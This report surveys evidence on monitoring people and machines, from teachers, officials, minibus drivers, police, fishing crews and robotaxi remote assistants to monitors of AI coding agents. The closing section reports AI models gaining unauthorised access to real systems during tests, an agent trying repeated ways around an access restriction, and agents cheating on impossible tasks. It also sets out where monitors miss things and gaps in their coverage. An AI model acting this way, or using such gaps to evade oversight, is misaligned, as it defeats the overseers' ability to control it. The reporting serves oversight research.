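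The visits also show how reliable the photographs were. In the 1,337 cases with both a visit and camera data for the same day, the two agreed 80% of the time. In another 13%, the school was open but the photographs broke the rules, often because they were less than five hours apart. In the remaining 7%, the photographs were valid but the visitor found the school closed. On most of these days, the teacher was there for both pictures but away in between. The design left about five hours a day unobserved, but teachers were away during that time on only 4% of the days that the visitors checked.

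Duflo and colleagues found no sign that teachers turned up for the photographs and then neglected the lessons, as the multitask problem suggests they might. When visitors arrived at an open school, teachers in both groups were equally likely to be in the classroom, to be talking to the pupils and to have used the blackboard. Pupils in the camera schools received about 30% more days of teaching, and after a year their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. By early 2006, 26% of them had moved on to government schools, compared with 16% of the other pupils.

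Attending more often apparently did not lead teachers to put less effort into teaching. Interviews with 15 teachers suggested that they prepared little and followed a fixed routine, so once they had given up a day's other work to be at school, teaching took little extra effort. The visitors' checks were too crude to distinguish a good lesson from a poor one, but the tests measured the result directly.

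### Separating the camera from the pay

The teachers' trial introduced cameras and a new pay rule together. A third group with cameras and flat pay would have separated their effects, but Seva Mandir could not arrange one. Duflo and colleagues instead used a feature of the pay formula. A teacher who has worked only five days, with five left in the month, will earn 500 rupees whether or not they work those days, though the camera still records every absence. On the first day of the next month, attendance affects pay again.

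In one estimate, attendance among teachers who had missed the ten-day threshold jumped by 46 percentage points when a new month began, while teachers who had passed it showed no such jump. This suggests that the camera was not the main reason teachers came to work, since the change of month would then have hardly mattered. Fear of dismissal is also unlikely to explain the jump, because the charity judged teachers on a year or more of attendance and dismissed nobody during the study.

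The researchers then fitted a model of teachers' daily decisions to data from the camera schools and used it to predict attendance without the bonus. Predictions from their preferred versions were close to attendance in the comparison schools, and one matched it exactly, at 12.9 days a month. This suggests that the camera alone had little effect. But the result depends on how the model treats differences between teachers and runs of absence, since the simplest version predicted only 1.3 days. The comparison teachers also faced occasional visits from the charity and scoldings at staff meetings, so the estimate covers only the effect of additional monitoring.

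A later scheme for government nurses in Rajasthan, described by Duflo and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. The nurses had to record their attendance with time and date stamps. The government threatened to halve the pay of anyone absent half the time and to dismiss persistent absentees. Absence fell by about half in the first few months, while the government enforced these penalties. The government then began to excuse large numbers of absences after the fact. The time stamps continued, but absence soon returned to the level of the control group.

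### An effect before anyone reads the reports

A record can also affect behaviour through what people expect to happen. In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began handing out cheques worth about $0.9 billion to 5.7 million farmers, who needed the money before the monsoon to pay for seed, fertiliser and labour. Agricultural officers organised a meeting in each village to distribute the cheques. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, run with the government, that tested whether phone calls to farmers could improve delivery. The government told 122 randomly chosen officers, but not the other 376, that a call centre would ring at least 100 farmers in their area and report the results to them and their supervisors.

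Bank records showed whether and when each of the 5.7 million farmers cashed the cheque. In the areas without announced monitoring, 83% eventually did. The announcement raised this share by 1.3 percentage points, which meant 7.8% fewer farmers went without their money. The share who cashed their cheques before the rains rose by 2.4 points, from 69%. These effects are small, but the calls cost only 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered. The banks already kept a close record of the cheques, so calls might achieve more where no such record exists.

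The officers and their supervisors received the reports in July, after farmers had cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. The difference between the two groups appeared soon after the announcement and did not grow after the reports, so the officers must have responded to the prospect of monitoring. No bonus or penalty depended on the results, but Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that officers cared how they would look to their superiors and peers.

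About 40% of farmers had no phone number on the government's list, so an officer could have neglected them without affecting the reports. The bank data show no sign of this. Village meetings probably helped, because an officer who publicises a meeting reaches farmers with and without phones. Bribes were harder to study because the bank records do not show them, and farmers mentioned too few in the calls for a useful comparison of the two groups.

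The farmers' answers matched the bank records 88.6% of the time. Muralidharan and colleagues consider this accurate enough to identify officers who need prompting, but perhaps not to justify serious action against an officer without several rounds of data. Sampling error alone is a reason for caution, because if 83% of an officer's farmers receive their money, a random sample of 100 will usually show between 76% and 90%.

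### The same trackers, with and without a reader

*Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021) reports an experiment in Nairobi designed to separate the recording of data from the owner's access to it. The researchers fitted tracking devices to 255 minibuses and gave 126 of the owners an app that displayed the data. The other 129 owners had to wait six months for the app. All the drivers knew about the device, but the researchers did not tell them whether the owner could see its data.

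A minibus driver in Nairobi owes the owner a fixed sum each day, about $31 in this sample, and keeps the rest of the fares. This is close to renting the vehicle, so in theory the owner doesn't need to monitor the driver's effort. But the owner pays for repairs, so the driver can make money at the owner's expense by taking a bumpy shortcut around a traffic jam.

By the sixth month, minibuses whose owners had the app were running almost an hour and a half longer per day, an increase of about 10%. Over the whole study, they stayed about 400 metres closer to their licensed routes on average. Trackers measured both outcomes in both groups, but the financial results relied on owners' reports. Owners with the app reported repair costs that were 46% lower by the sixth month and profits that were about 12% higher in the fourth and fifth. The researchers departed from their registered analysis plan,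 which pooled all six months, to show how the effects developed over time.

The trackers did not count passengers, and owners with the app knew no more about the day's fares than owners without it. Drivers worked longer for roughly the same revenue. Using an economic model, Kelley and colleagues estimate that the job became about 7% less valuable to drivers, while most of the benefit went to the owners. At the end of the study, owners with the app had 0.145 more vehicles on average. The journal version, *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024), describes the evidence of firm growth as suggestive.

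The app also showed safety alerts. In an earlier version of the study, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer report that the alerts did not make driving safer, and that safety improved only when drivers also received cash incentives. The owners curbed the driving that damaged their vehicles but did not make their drivers safer, perhaps because damage costs them money while much of the danger from reckless driving falls on passengers and pedestrians.

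### Cameras without a measurable effect

Many people expected body cameras to reduce police violence and make both officers and the public behave better. In 2015 and 2016 the police department in Washington, DC, assigned cameras at random to 1,189 of 2,224 officers. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, compared the two groups over at least seven months. The table shows the estimated change per 1,000 officers per year, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

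| Outcome | Change with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uses of force | +74 | −97 to +245 |
| Complaints from the public | +57 | −23 to +137 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | −671 to +415 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the trial found no effect on court outcomes or other police activity. The officers with cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 per officer in the control group.

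Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations for the lack of effect. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras, or bystanders' phones and security cameras may already have had whatever effect a camera can have. But the researchers also found no effect on the use of force at night, when fewer other cameras are around. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras could have influenced both groups. However, reported force and complaints did not change in either group after the cameras arrived.

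A more serious problem is that the figures for force come from the officers' own reports. If cameras made officers use less force but report a larger share of it, the two changes could cancel out. Yokum and colleagues think it implausible that unreported incidents hide a large effect. Complaints come from the public, so they do not depend on officers' reports. They also show no improvement, although many people with a grievance never complain.

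The trial varied who wore a camera, but not how often supervisors watched the footage or what they did about it, so it didn't test whether cameras would work better with regular review. In an earlier series of trials in Britain and the United States, use of force appeared to rise with cameras at some sites and fall at others.

### What cameras on fishing boats miss

Fisheries provide some of the best measurements of what cameras miss, because researchers can compare the footage with the notes of a trained observer on board. In Hawaii, researchers tested cameras on 18 longliners, boats that fish with very long lines carrying many hooks. Two cameras on each boat filmed the crew hauling in the lines, and reviewers watched the footage on land. According to *Wespac*, an Environment Hawai‘i news report on the trials, the reviewers identified target fish, turtles, seabirds and marine mammals about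 as accurately as the observers. But they missed about half of the sharks the observers saw, and many of the unwanted fish that crews threw back.

Crews bring the fish they want onto the deck, in front of the camera, and often release the others in the water beside the boat. The camera therefore works best for fish that an inspector could also count in port, and worst for discards, which leave no other trace. Gilman and Zimring (2018), in *Meeting the objectives of fisheries observer programs*, found a similar pattern when they reviewed comparisons of cameras and observers. The two mostly agreed, but cameras were weaker on some discarded species, on whether an animal was alive and on whether the crew had used particular equipment. Some of this has improved. NOAA's *Data Collectable Using Electronic Monitoring Systems Compared to At-Sea Observers* (2024), a report from the US ocean fisheries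 agency, cites work in which reviewers used footage to assess the likely condition of turtles, whales and dolphins after release.

Observers also record much that the camera system was not designed to capture. *Capability of a pilot fisheries electronic monitoring system* lists 101 kinds of information that researchers and inspectors wanted from observers. The cameras tested did not collect 64 of these, though better camera positions, extra sensors and help from the crew could supply most of them. The crew's help matters because a fisher can hide a fish from the camera, deliberately or not, by turning away or releasing it on the wrong side of the boat.

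Without cameras, overseers must often rely on the crew's own logbook, which can be a far worse record. On longliners near Palau, in the western Pacific, catch rates from camera footage were about ten times as high as those from logbooks, according to *Precision of Data from Alternative Fisheries Monitoring Sources*. The logbooks also listed about half as many species. Carrying a camera did not noticeably change what crews wrote down. In Australia, however, a study of 44 vessels found that reporting improved after the government made cameras compulsory in several fisheries, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Electronic Monitoring on Fishing Vessels Improves Self-Reporting* (2019).

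In the Australian system, trained reviewers on shore check the footage, which gives crews a reason to keep an accurate log. But neither study assigned cameras at random, and the fleets differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether checking the footage caused the difference.

Checking also takes time. *Effectiveness of fully documented fisheries to estimate discards* reports that, in a trial with cameras on 14 boats, inspecting 56% of 1,523 hauls took about 582 hours of work. That is about 41 minutes per haul, and inspecting every haul at that rate would have taken more than 1,000 hours.

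### From a record to a consequence

A worker who neglects a job suffers for it only if the record shows the lapse, someone reads that part of the record, and the reader acts on it. If $L$ is the penalty, the expected loss is

$$p_{\text{recorded}} \times p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{acted on}} \times L$$

In the earlier inspection example, skipping a job saved 10 and the penalty was 100. Suppose a camera now catches 90% of lapses, and a supervisor reviews half of the footage and acts on one in five of the lapses seen there. The expected penalty for skipping is then 9, still less than the 10 saved. A perfect camera would raise the expected penalty only to 10, while acting on two in five with the original camera would raise it to 18.

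The nurses' scheme failed at the last step because the stamps still recorded absences but nurses were no longer penalized for them. The teachers' pay was harder to undermine because a formula set it from the photographs, so nobody had to decide each month whether to punish a particular teacher.

Workers respond to monitoring according to how likely they think they are to be caught and punished. The officers in Telangana had no experience of the phone calls and took the announcement seriously, while the nurses learned within months that the threats would not be carried out. The cheques went out over a few weeks, so the Telangana trial can't show how long an announcement would keep working if nobody acted on the reports.

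The Kenyan results show that the interests of the person reading the record matter as well as the worker's, so deciding who can see a record is important even when the technology is introduced for another purpose. Houeix (2026) points out that digital tools that make daily work easier to record also involve a choice, often implicit, about who sees the data, in how much detail and when.

### Lessons that rest on human motives

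The officers in Telangana changed how they worked after a video conference because they understood it and cared about their reputation or prospects. A robot running a fixed control program would carry on as before. Announcing inspections would have no effect on a reinforcement learning program until some of them produced scores. A language model can at least read the announcement, but trials on officials give little indication of how it would respond.

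The good teaching in the camera schools is probably the most dangerous result to generalise to machines. Several teachers said they liked seeing their pupils learn, and teaching was an easy routine once they were in the classroom. A robot whose reward depended only on the two photographs would have no such reason to teach between them. If moving around used energy that counted against its score, training would favour standing still all day. The low rate of midday absence is not reassuring either, because a robot in training can discover a loophole that most teachers did not use, and the reward can then reinforce it.

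Monitoring also has some drawbacks that apply only to people. The Kenyan drivers worked harder without earning noticeably more, and they might have left for another minibus if an owner had pushed them further. A robot does not resign, so its owner doesn't get this warning when demands become unreasonable.

A camera's blind spots, by contrast, have little to do with the motives of whoever is being monitored. A camera misses a shark released out of frame whether a person or a machine released it, and the footage takes just as long to review. Owners can also ignore safety alerts when the driver isn't human. The owner of a driverless minibus would have the same reasons to worry about damage to the axles and overlook the danger to pedestrians.

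## Robotaxis and delivery robots under remote supervision

In the trials of remote driving, each operator had a single vehicle. Companies that run robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have far fewer remote staff per vehicle. Each car drives itself and contacts a remote assistant only when it is stuck or uncertain how to proceed. It can reject the assistant's advice, and if it can't reach anyone, it should enter a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over.

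### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. They receive live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, which cites the company's blog.

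These numbers work out to about 43 cars per assistant. If every car were on the road at once, the assistants could keep up only if the average car needed less than 1.4 minutes of help per hour. This is a rough ceiling, since some cars are always parked or charging, but outsiders can't make a much better estimate without knowing how often the cars request help.

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how often their vehicles request remote help: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report his staff compiled from the replies in March. The number alone would need careful interpretation, because it would count requests made out of caution together with requests from cars that were stuck. But the companies could publish the reasons for the requests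 along with the number.

Nearly all the companies said their assistants do not drive the cars. The exception in the report is Tesla, whose assistants can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour. Many of the interventions that the trainees in Las Vegas needed came at even lower speeds.

### Delays on the link and delays in the queue

Markey's office also asked how long signals take to travel between car and assistant. The table shows the one-way delays in milliseconds, with a dash where the report gives no figure:

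| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | — |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 | — |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | — |
| Nuro | 200 | — |
| Zoox | — | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | — | — |

The report treats the spread as a serious risk and cites Neumeier's simulator study, in which people who were steering drove worse with a delay of 300 milliseconds. It also acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. When a car is standing still and waiting for an answer, the extra 100 milliseconds from the Philippines matter little compared with the seconds a person needs to understand the scene. Delay matters much more for Tesla's remote driving, but Tesla gave no figure for it.

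None of these numbers includes the time a request waits for a free assistant. A question that arrives in 150 milliseconds can still wait ten minutes for an answer.

### The school bus in Austin

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened next:

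1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car overtook the Waymo car and passed the bus.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

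Why the assistant answered "No" is still unknown. NTSB has not published what the assistant saw, how long the assistant looked or how many other requests were waiting, and NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or received an outdated picture. The licence explanation seems unlikely, because only Waymo's overseas staff can work with just a local licence. An outdated picture would require a long delay, since the bus had its signals on while the car stood waiting. The assistant may have seen steady traffic passing the bus and concluded that it was not loading, but this is a guess.

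Every company told the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the case also tests that assurance. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", and Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions. But a car needs its own assessment of a situation to recognize dangerous advice, and it requests help mainly when its software can't make one.

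Suppose remote assistants are right 98% of the time when asked whether a school bus's signals are active. If a car's software initially puts the probability of active signals at 50%, a "No" should lower it to 2%, and the car should drive on. If the initial probability is 90%, a "No" should lower it only to 16%, which is still far too high to pass the bus. The car could stay where it is while a second assistant checks. The NTSB has not reported what initial probability the Waymo car's software assigned.

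Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates, and the company issued a formal recall in December.

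In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began examining whether that remedy was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents came after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

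From outside, the January incident looks the same as the fault in the recall, because the car stopped and then drove on. A camera on the bus would record the same thing whether faulty software or a remote assistant's wrong answer caused this. Only the company's logs can show which it was, and the cause determines the remedy, since a software update won't stop an assistant from misreading a picture.

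### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding, and wait for the reply. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). During the outage, hundreds of cars requested confirmation within a few hours. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests built up.

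Waymo (2026) gave the details to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis in the state. The first lights failed around noon and caused few problems. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include some made for other reasons, such as congestion.

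In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation.

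Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These delays occurred while Waymo's cars were also unable to reach the company's remote assistants. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

Queueing formulas usually assume that vehicles need help independently of one another, and a power cut breaks this assumption. As an illustration, suppose that all 829 cars are out at once, that all 70 assistants serve only them, that each answer takes one minute, and that a car reaches a dark signal after every three minutes of driving. The wait then depends on how often a car asks:

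| The car asks at | Typical wait for an assistant |
|---|---|
| one dark signal in four | almost none |
| one dark signal in two | about 5 minutes |
| every dark signal | about 8 minutes |

With cars requesting help at every second signal, Waymo would need roughly 50 more assistants to clear the queue. Halving the requests would also clear it, without any hiring, and Waymo chose this kind of remedy. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert. However, the cars now make more decisions without human input. Police officers were directing traffic at some junctions that evening, and a human check is probably worth having in those situations.

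Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Before Waymo explained the stalls, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* listed three possible causes: the cars lost their wireless links, they rejected the advice they received, or the company handled the queue of requests badly.

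Waymo's account confirms a backlog but doesn't settle whether some cars also lost contact. The power cut disrupted mobile networks too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. When that happens, the order in which remote staff answer the cars matters as well as the speed, because the car at the front has to move first.

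### When stopping or pulling over goes wrong

Several companies told Markey's office that their cars seek a minimal risk condition when they can't reach an assistant in time. In San Francisco, some cars instead waited in traffic lanes. Smith doubts that waiting in a traffic lane should count as a safe state and wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for "minimal risk condition."

A car's dependence on remote help affects how engineers classify it. At SAE's Level 4, a car must manage its own failures and stop safely without relying on a person. Smith argues that a system that pauses in a traffic lane until somebody helps may belong at Level 3, where the car depends on a human to respond.

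Moving out of the way can be worse than stopping. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes one such case in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. On the evening of 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer, and injured her further by dragging her more than 20 feet (about six metres).

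Remote assistants saw parts of this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated, and its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state, quotes notes from Cruise's own interviews with the assistants. One had seen the woman land on the car's bonnet and had heard the bumps. Another had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side". If that is right, the car began the harmful movement before the second assistant could have stopped it. Quinn Emanuel could not question either assistant.

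In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. The car braked and stopped in its lane. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had minor injuries and had walked to the side of the road, so the case doesn't show what the car would have done with somebody underneath it. Still, waiting for a person to look before moving is the better default after a collision, even if the car blocks traffic.

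### The video that regulators did not see

Cruise's staff received a 14-second video within minutes of the collision. It showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the dragging, so it was equally consistent with the car having stopped and stayed put. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 am, but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28 am, after it had processed all the other data from the car. In the meantime, an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and told colleagues at 3:45 am.

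More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise had decided to play the long video without explaining it, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging in the meeting with NHTSA. An employee shared the video from a home computer, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants also recalled that the presenter once paused the video after the impact to take questions and never resumed it.

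Connection problems probably spoiled two other briefings. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video without trouble and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

A poor link explains only part of what went wrong. That afternoon, Cruise sent NHTSA a written report that was supposed to describe what happened after the crash. It left out the dragging, although a sentence about it would have needed almost no bandwidth. NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash.

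Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found no evidence that anyone had intended to mislead them. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Cruise later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had provided a false record to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Regulators also oversee from a distance, and the company that chooses what they see has a large stake in what they conclude.

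### Delivery robots in Seoul

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, started a robot service in Seoul's Gangnam district in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20. The robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, and one operator can oversee more than 20 of them, up from two or three at the start, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the system now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. The company credits this change for much of the improvement.

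The headline is about journeys, but the 0.8% figure is a share of distance, which makes a large difference. On a trip of 1.5 kilometres, 0.8% is 12 metres. That would mean six interventions for every ten trips if a person typically guides a robot for 20 metres at a time, or six for every hundred trips if each intervention lasts 200 metres. A robot that stands still while it waits for an answer adds nothing to the distance.

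Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, perhaps mostly because the software improved. But an operator who no longer watches can't step in when a robot doesn't detect its own mistake, so some of the decline could reflect mistakes that nobody saw. Robots probably don't often get stuck unnoticed, since the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17% between March 2025 and October 2026 while the average trip became 17% longer.

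Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics lab, told the Korean news site iNews24 that earlier robots had a partial blind spot directly behind them (Jeon, 2026). He said this had caused no major problem because the robots mostly drive forwards. The new model has an additional rear camera.

### The companies' case for remote assistance

Robotaxi companies argue that advice is much safer than remote control because the car still does all the driving. The Santa Monica car braked by itself, and no assistant could have reacted in time to do it. If a link fails or an answer comes late, a car that only needs advice can usually wait. Waymo also argues that the quality of the network matters more than the assistant's distance. Its own figures show a longer delay from overseas, but the delay shouldn't matter much to a stationary car.

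Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure includes any such crashes that followed bad advice from remote assistants, but it excludes harm that involves no crash, such as a late ambulance. Human drivers also make the mistakes that assistants make. Of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin, five had human drivers, and four of those went past while the Waymo car was still waiting.

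Letting cars make unnecessary requests also makes sense, because a remote assistant's confirmation usually takes little effort. A company worried about its request count could easily make its cars send fewer requests without improving their driving, so regulators who want these counts should not treat a low one as proof of safety.

### Rules on remote assistance

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance in March 2026, according to Markey's report. Each company therefore decides how many cars an assistant covers, what delay is acceptable and which licence the assistant needs. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but this requirement does not cover cars that block the way without crashing. Markey has asked the agency to investigate and is preparing a bill. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*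 (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University also called for regulation after the power cut.

A limit on network latency would have changed little in San Francisco, where the cars were waiting for remote staff to respond. It would be more useful to limit how long a car waits for an answer, and to test that limit with a large part of the fleet requesting help at once.

California collects more information by requiring companies to report every stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to discuss the figures for the power cut in public, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the totals three weeks later, but the city still doesn't know where the stops happened or how long each one lasted. At a hearing in March, Waymo's representatives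 also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

San Francisco wants the Public Utilities Commission to publish such data and to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, along with joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the agency's new rules needed to address.

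Lawmakers will also have to define "remote driver." Shi and colleagues found that SAE's definition allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, as long as that person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls, while several other standards require the person to be outside. A rule for remote drivers could therefore cover different people depending on the definition it adopts. Neither definition would cover most robotaxi assistants, because they only give advice.

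## Software agents followed through logs and transcripts

The software agents discussed here are language models that work through a computer, for example by editing code, running programs or browsing the web. They can change a file or send data to another computer without anyone noticing, whereas a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place blocks traffic and draws complaints. Overseers of software agents therefore depend much more on the written record.

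### What the record contains and leaves out

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a billing program. The transcript begins with this request. It then records the agent's *tool calls*, which are commands such as "open this file" or "run the tests", and the output each tool returns. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. At the end, the agent writes a message describing what it did. An overseer with the whole transcript has the exact wording of every command, which is far more than the evaluators of the robot hand had.

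A transcript contains only what the tools returned, and the agent's actual effects may be different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A break-in can produce much the same text whether the target is a dummy or a company's server, so a reader who believes the target is simulated has little reason to worry.

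Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it came across transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January.

Other gaps have simpler causes. An agent running on someone's laptop with a home-made setup may never send its logs to the overseer. If an agent passes work to another agent, the details end up in a separate log. An agent may also act for a reason it never writes down.

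### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Some of these agents can read the code behind the company's safeguards and could try to change it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It receives the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level, and people see only the sessions it flags.

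Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them deliberate tests by staff. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI traced this partly to the wording of its own instructions, and changing the wording made such cases rarer but did not eliminate them.

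The monitor finishes its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session. If an agent does something harmful at the start of a four-hour session, the alert may come four and a half hours later. By then the company can still undo a change to the code, but it can't recall data that has left its systems. OpenAI hopes to shorten the delay and eventually to check some actions before the agent takes them.

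According to OpenAI, less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in unusual or local setups. This figure measures how much traffic the monitor missed, not how much misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave in 200 out of 20 million sessions, and the monitor reads 99.9% of sessions but recognises only 60% of the misbehaviour it reads. It then catches about 120 cases and misses 80, nearly all of them in sessions it read. OpenAI could not tell this from the alerts alone, because it would also have 120 alerts if there had been only 120 cases and the monitor had caught them all.

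IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor did flag every incident that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, and those cases are probably easier to catch. It also performed perfectly in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI describes that test as easier than real use in several respects.

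The coverage figure also needs caution. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on a three-week exercise by one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR estimated that monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). This estimate is for the system up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system. It may also count different traffic from the March figure.

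A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but it was not running at the time.

### Testing what a monitor can infer

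To find out how many cases a monitor misses, researchers need cases where they already know the truth. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of tests with such cases. They define *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This depends on both the agent and the monitor. An agent that reasons in French, for example, is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. The written reasoning only has to allow the right prediction, even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation.

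The tests establish the truth in three ways:

- *Intervention*: the researchers change one thing in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the agent's answer.
- *Process*: the researchers choose problems with few known solutions. One physics question about the speed of a particle has three, each of which relies on particular theorems. If the agent gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of these solutions in its reasoning.
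- *Outcome*: the result itself reveals what the agent did. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's program still passes the tests, the agent must have cheated.

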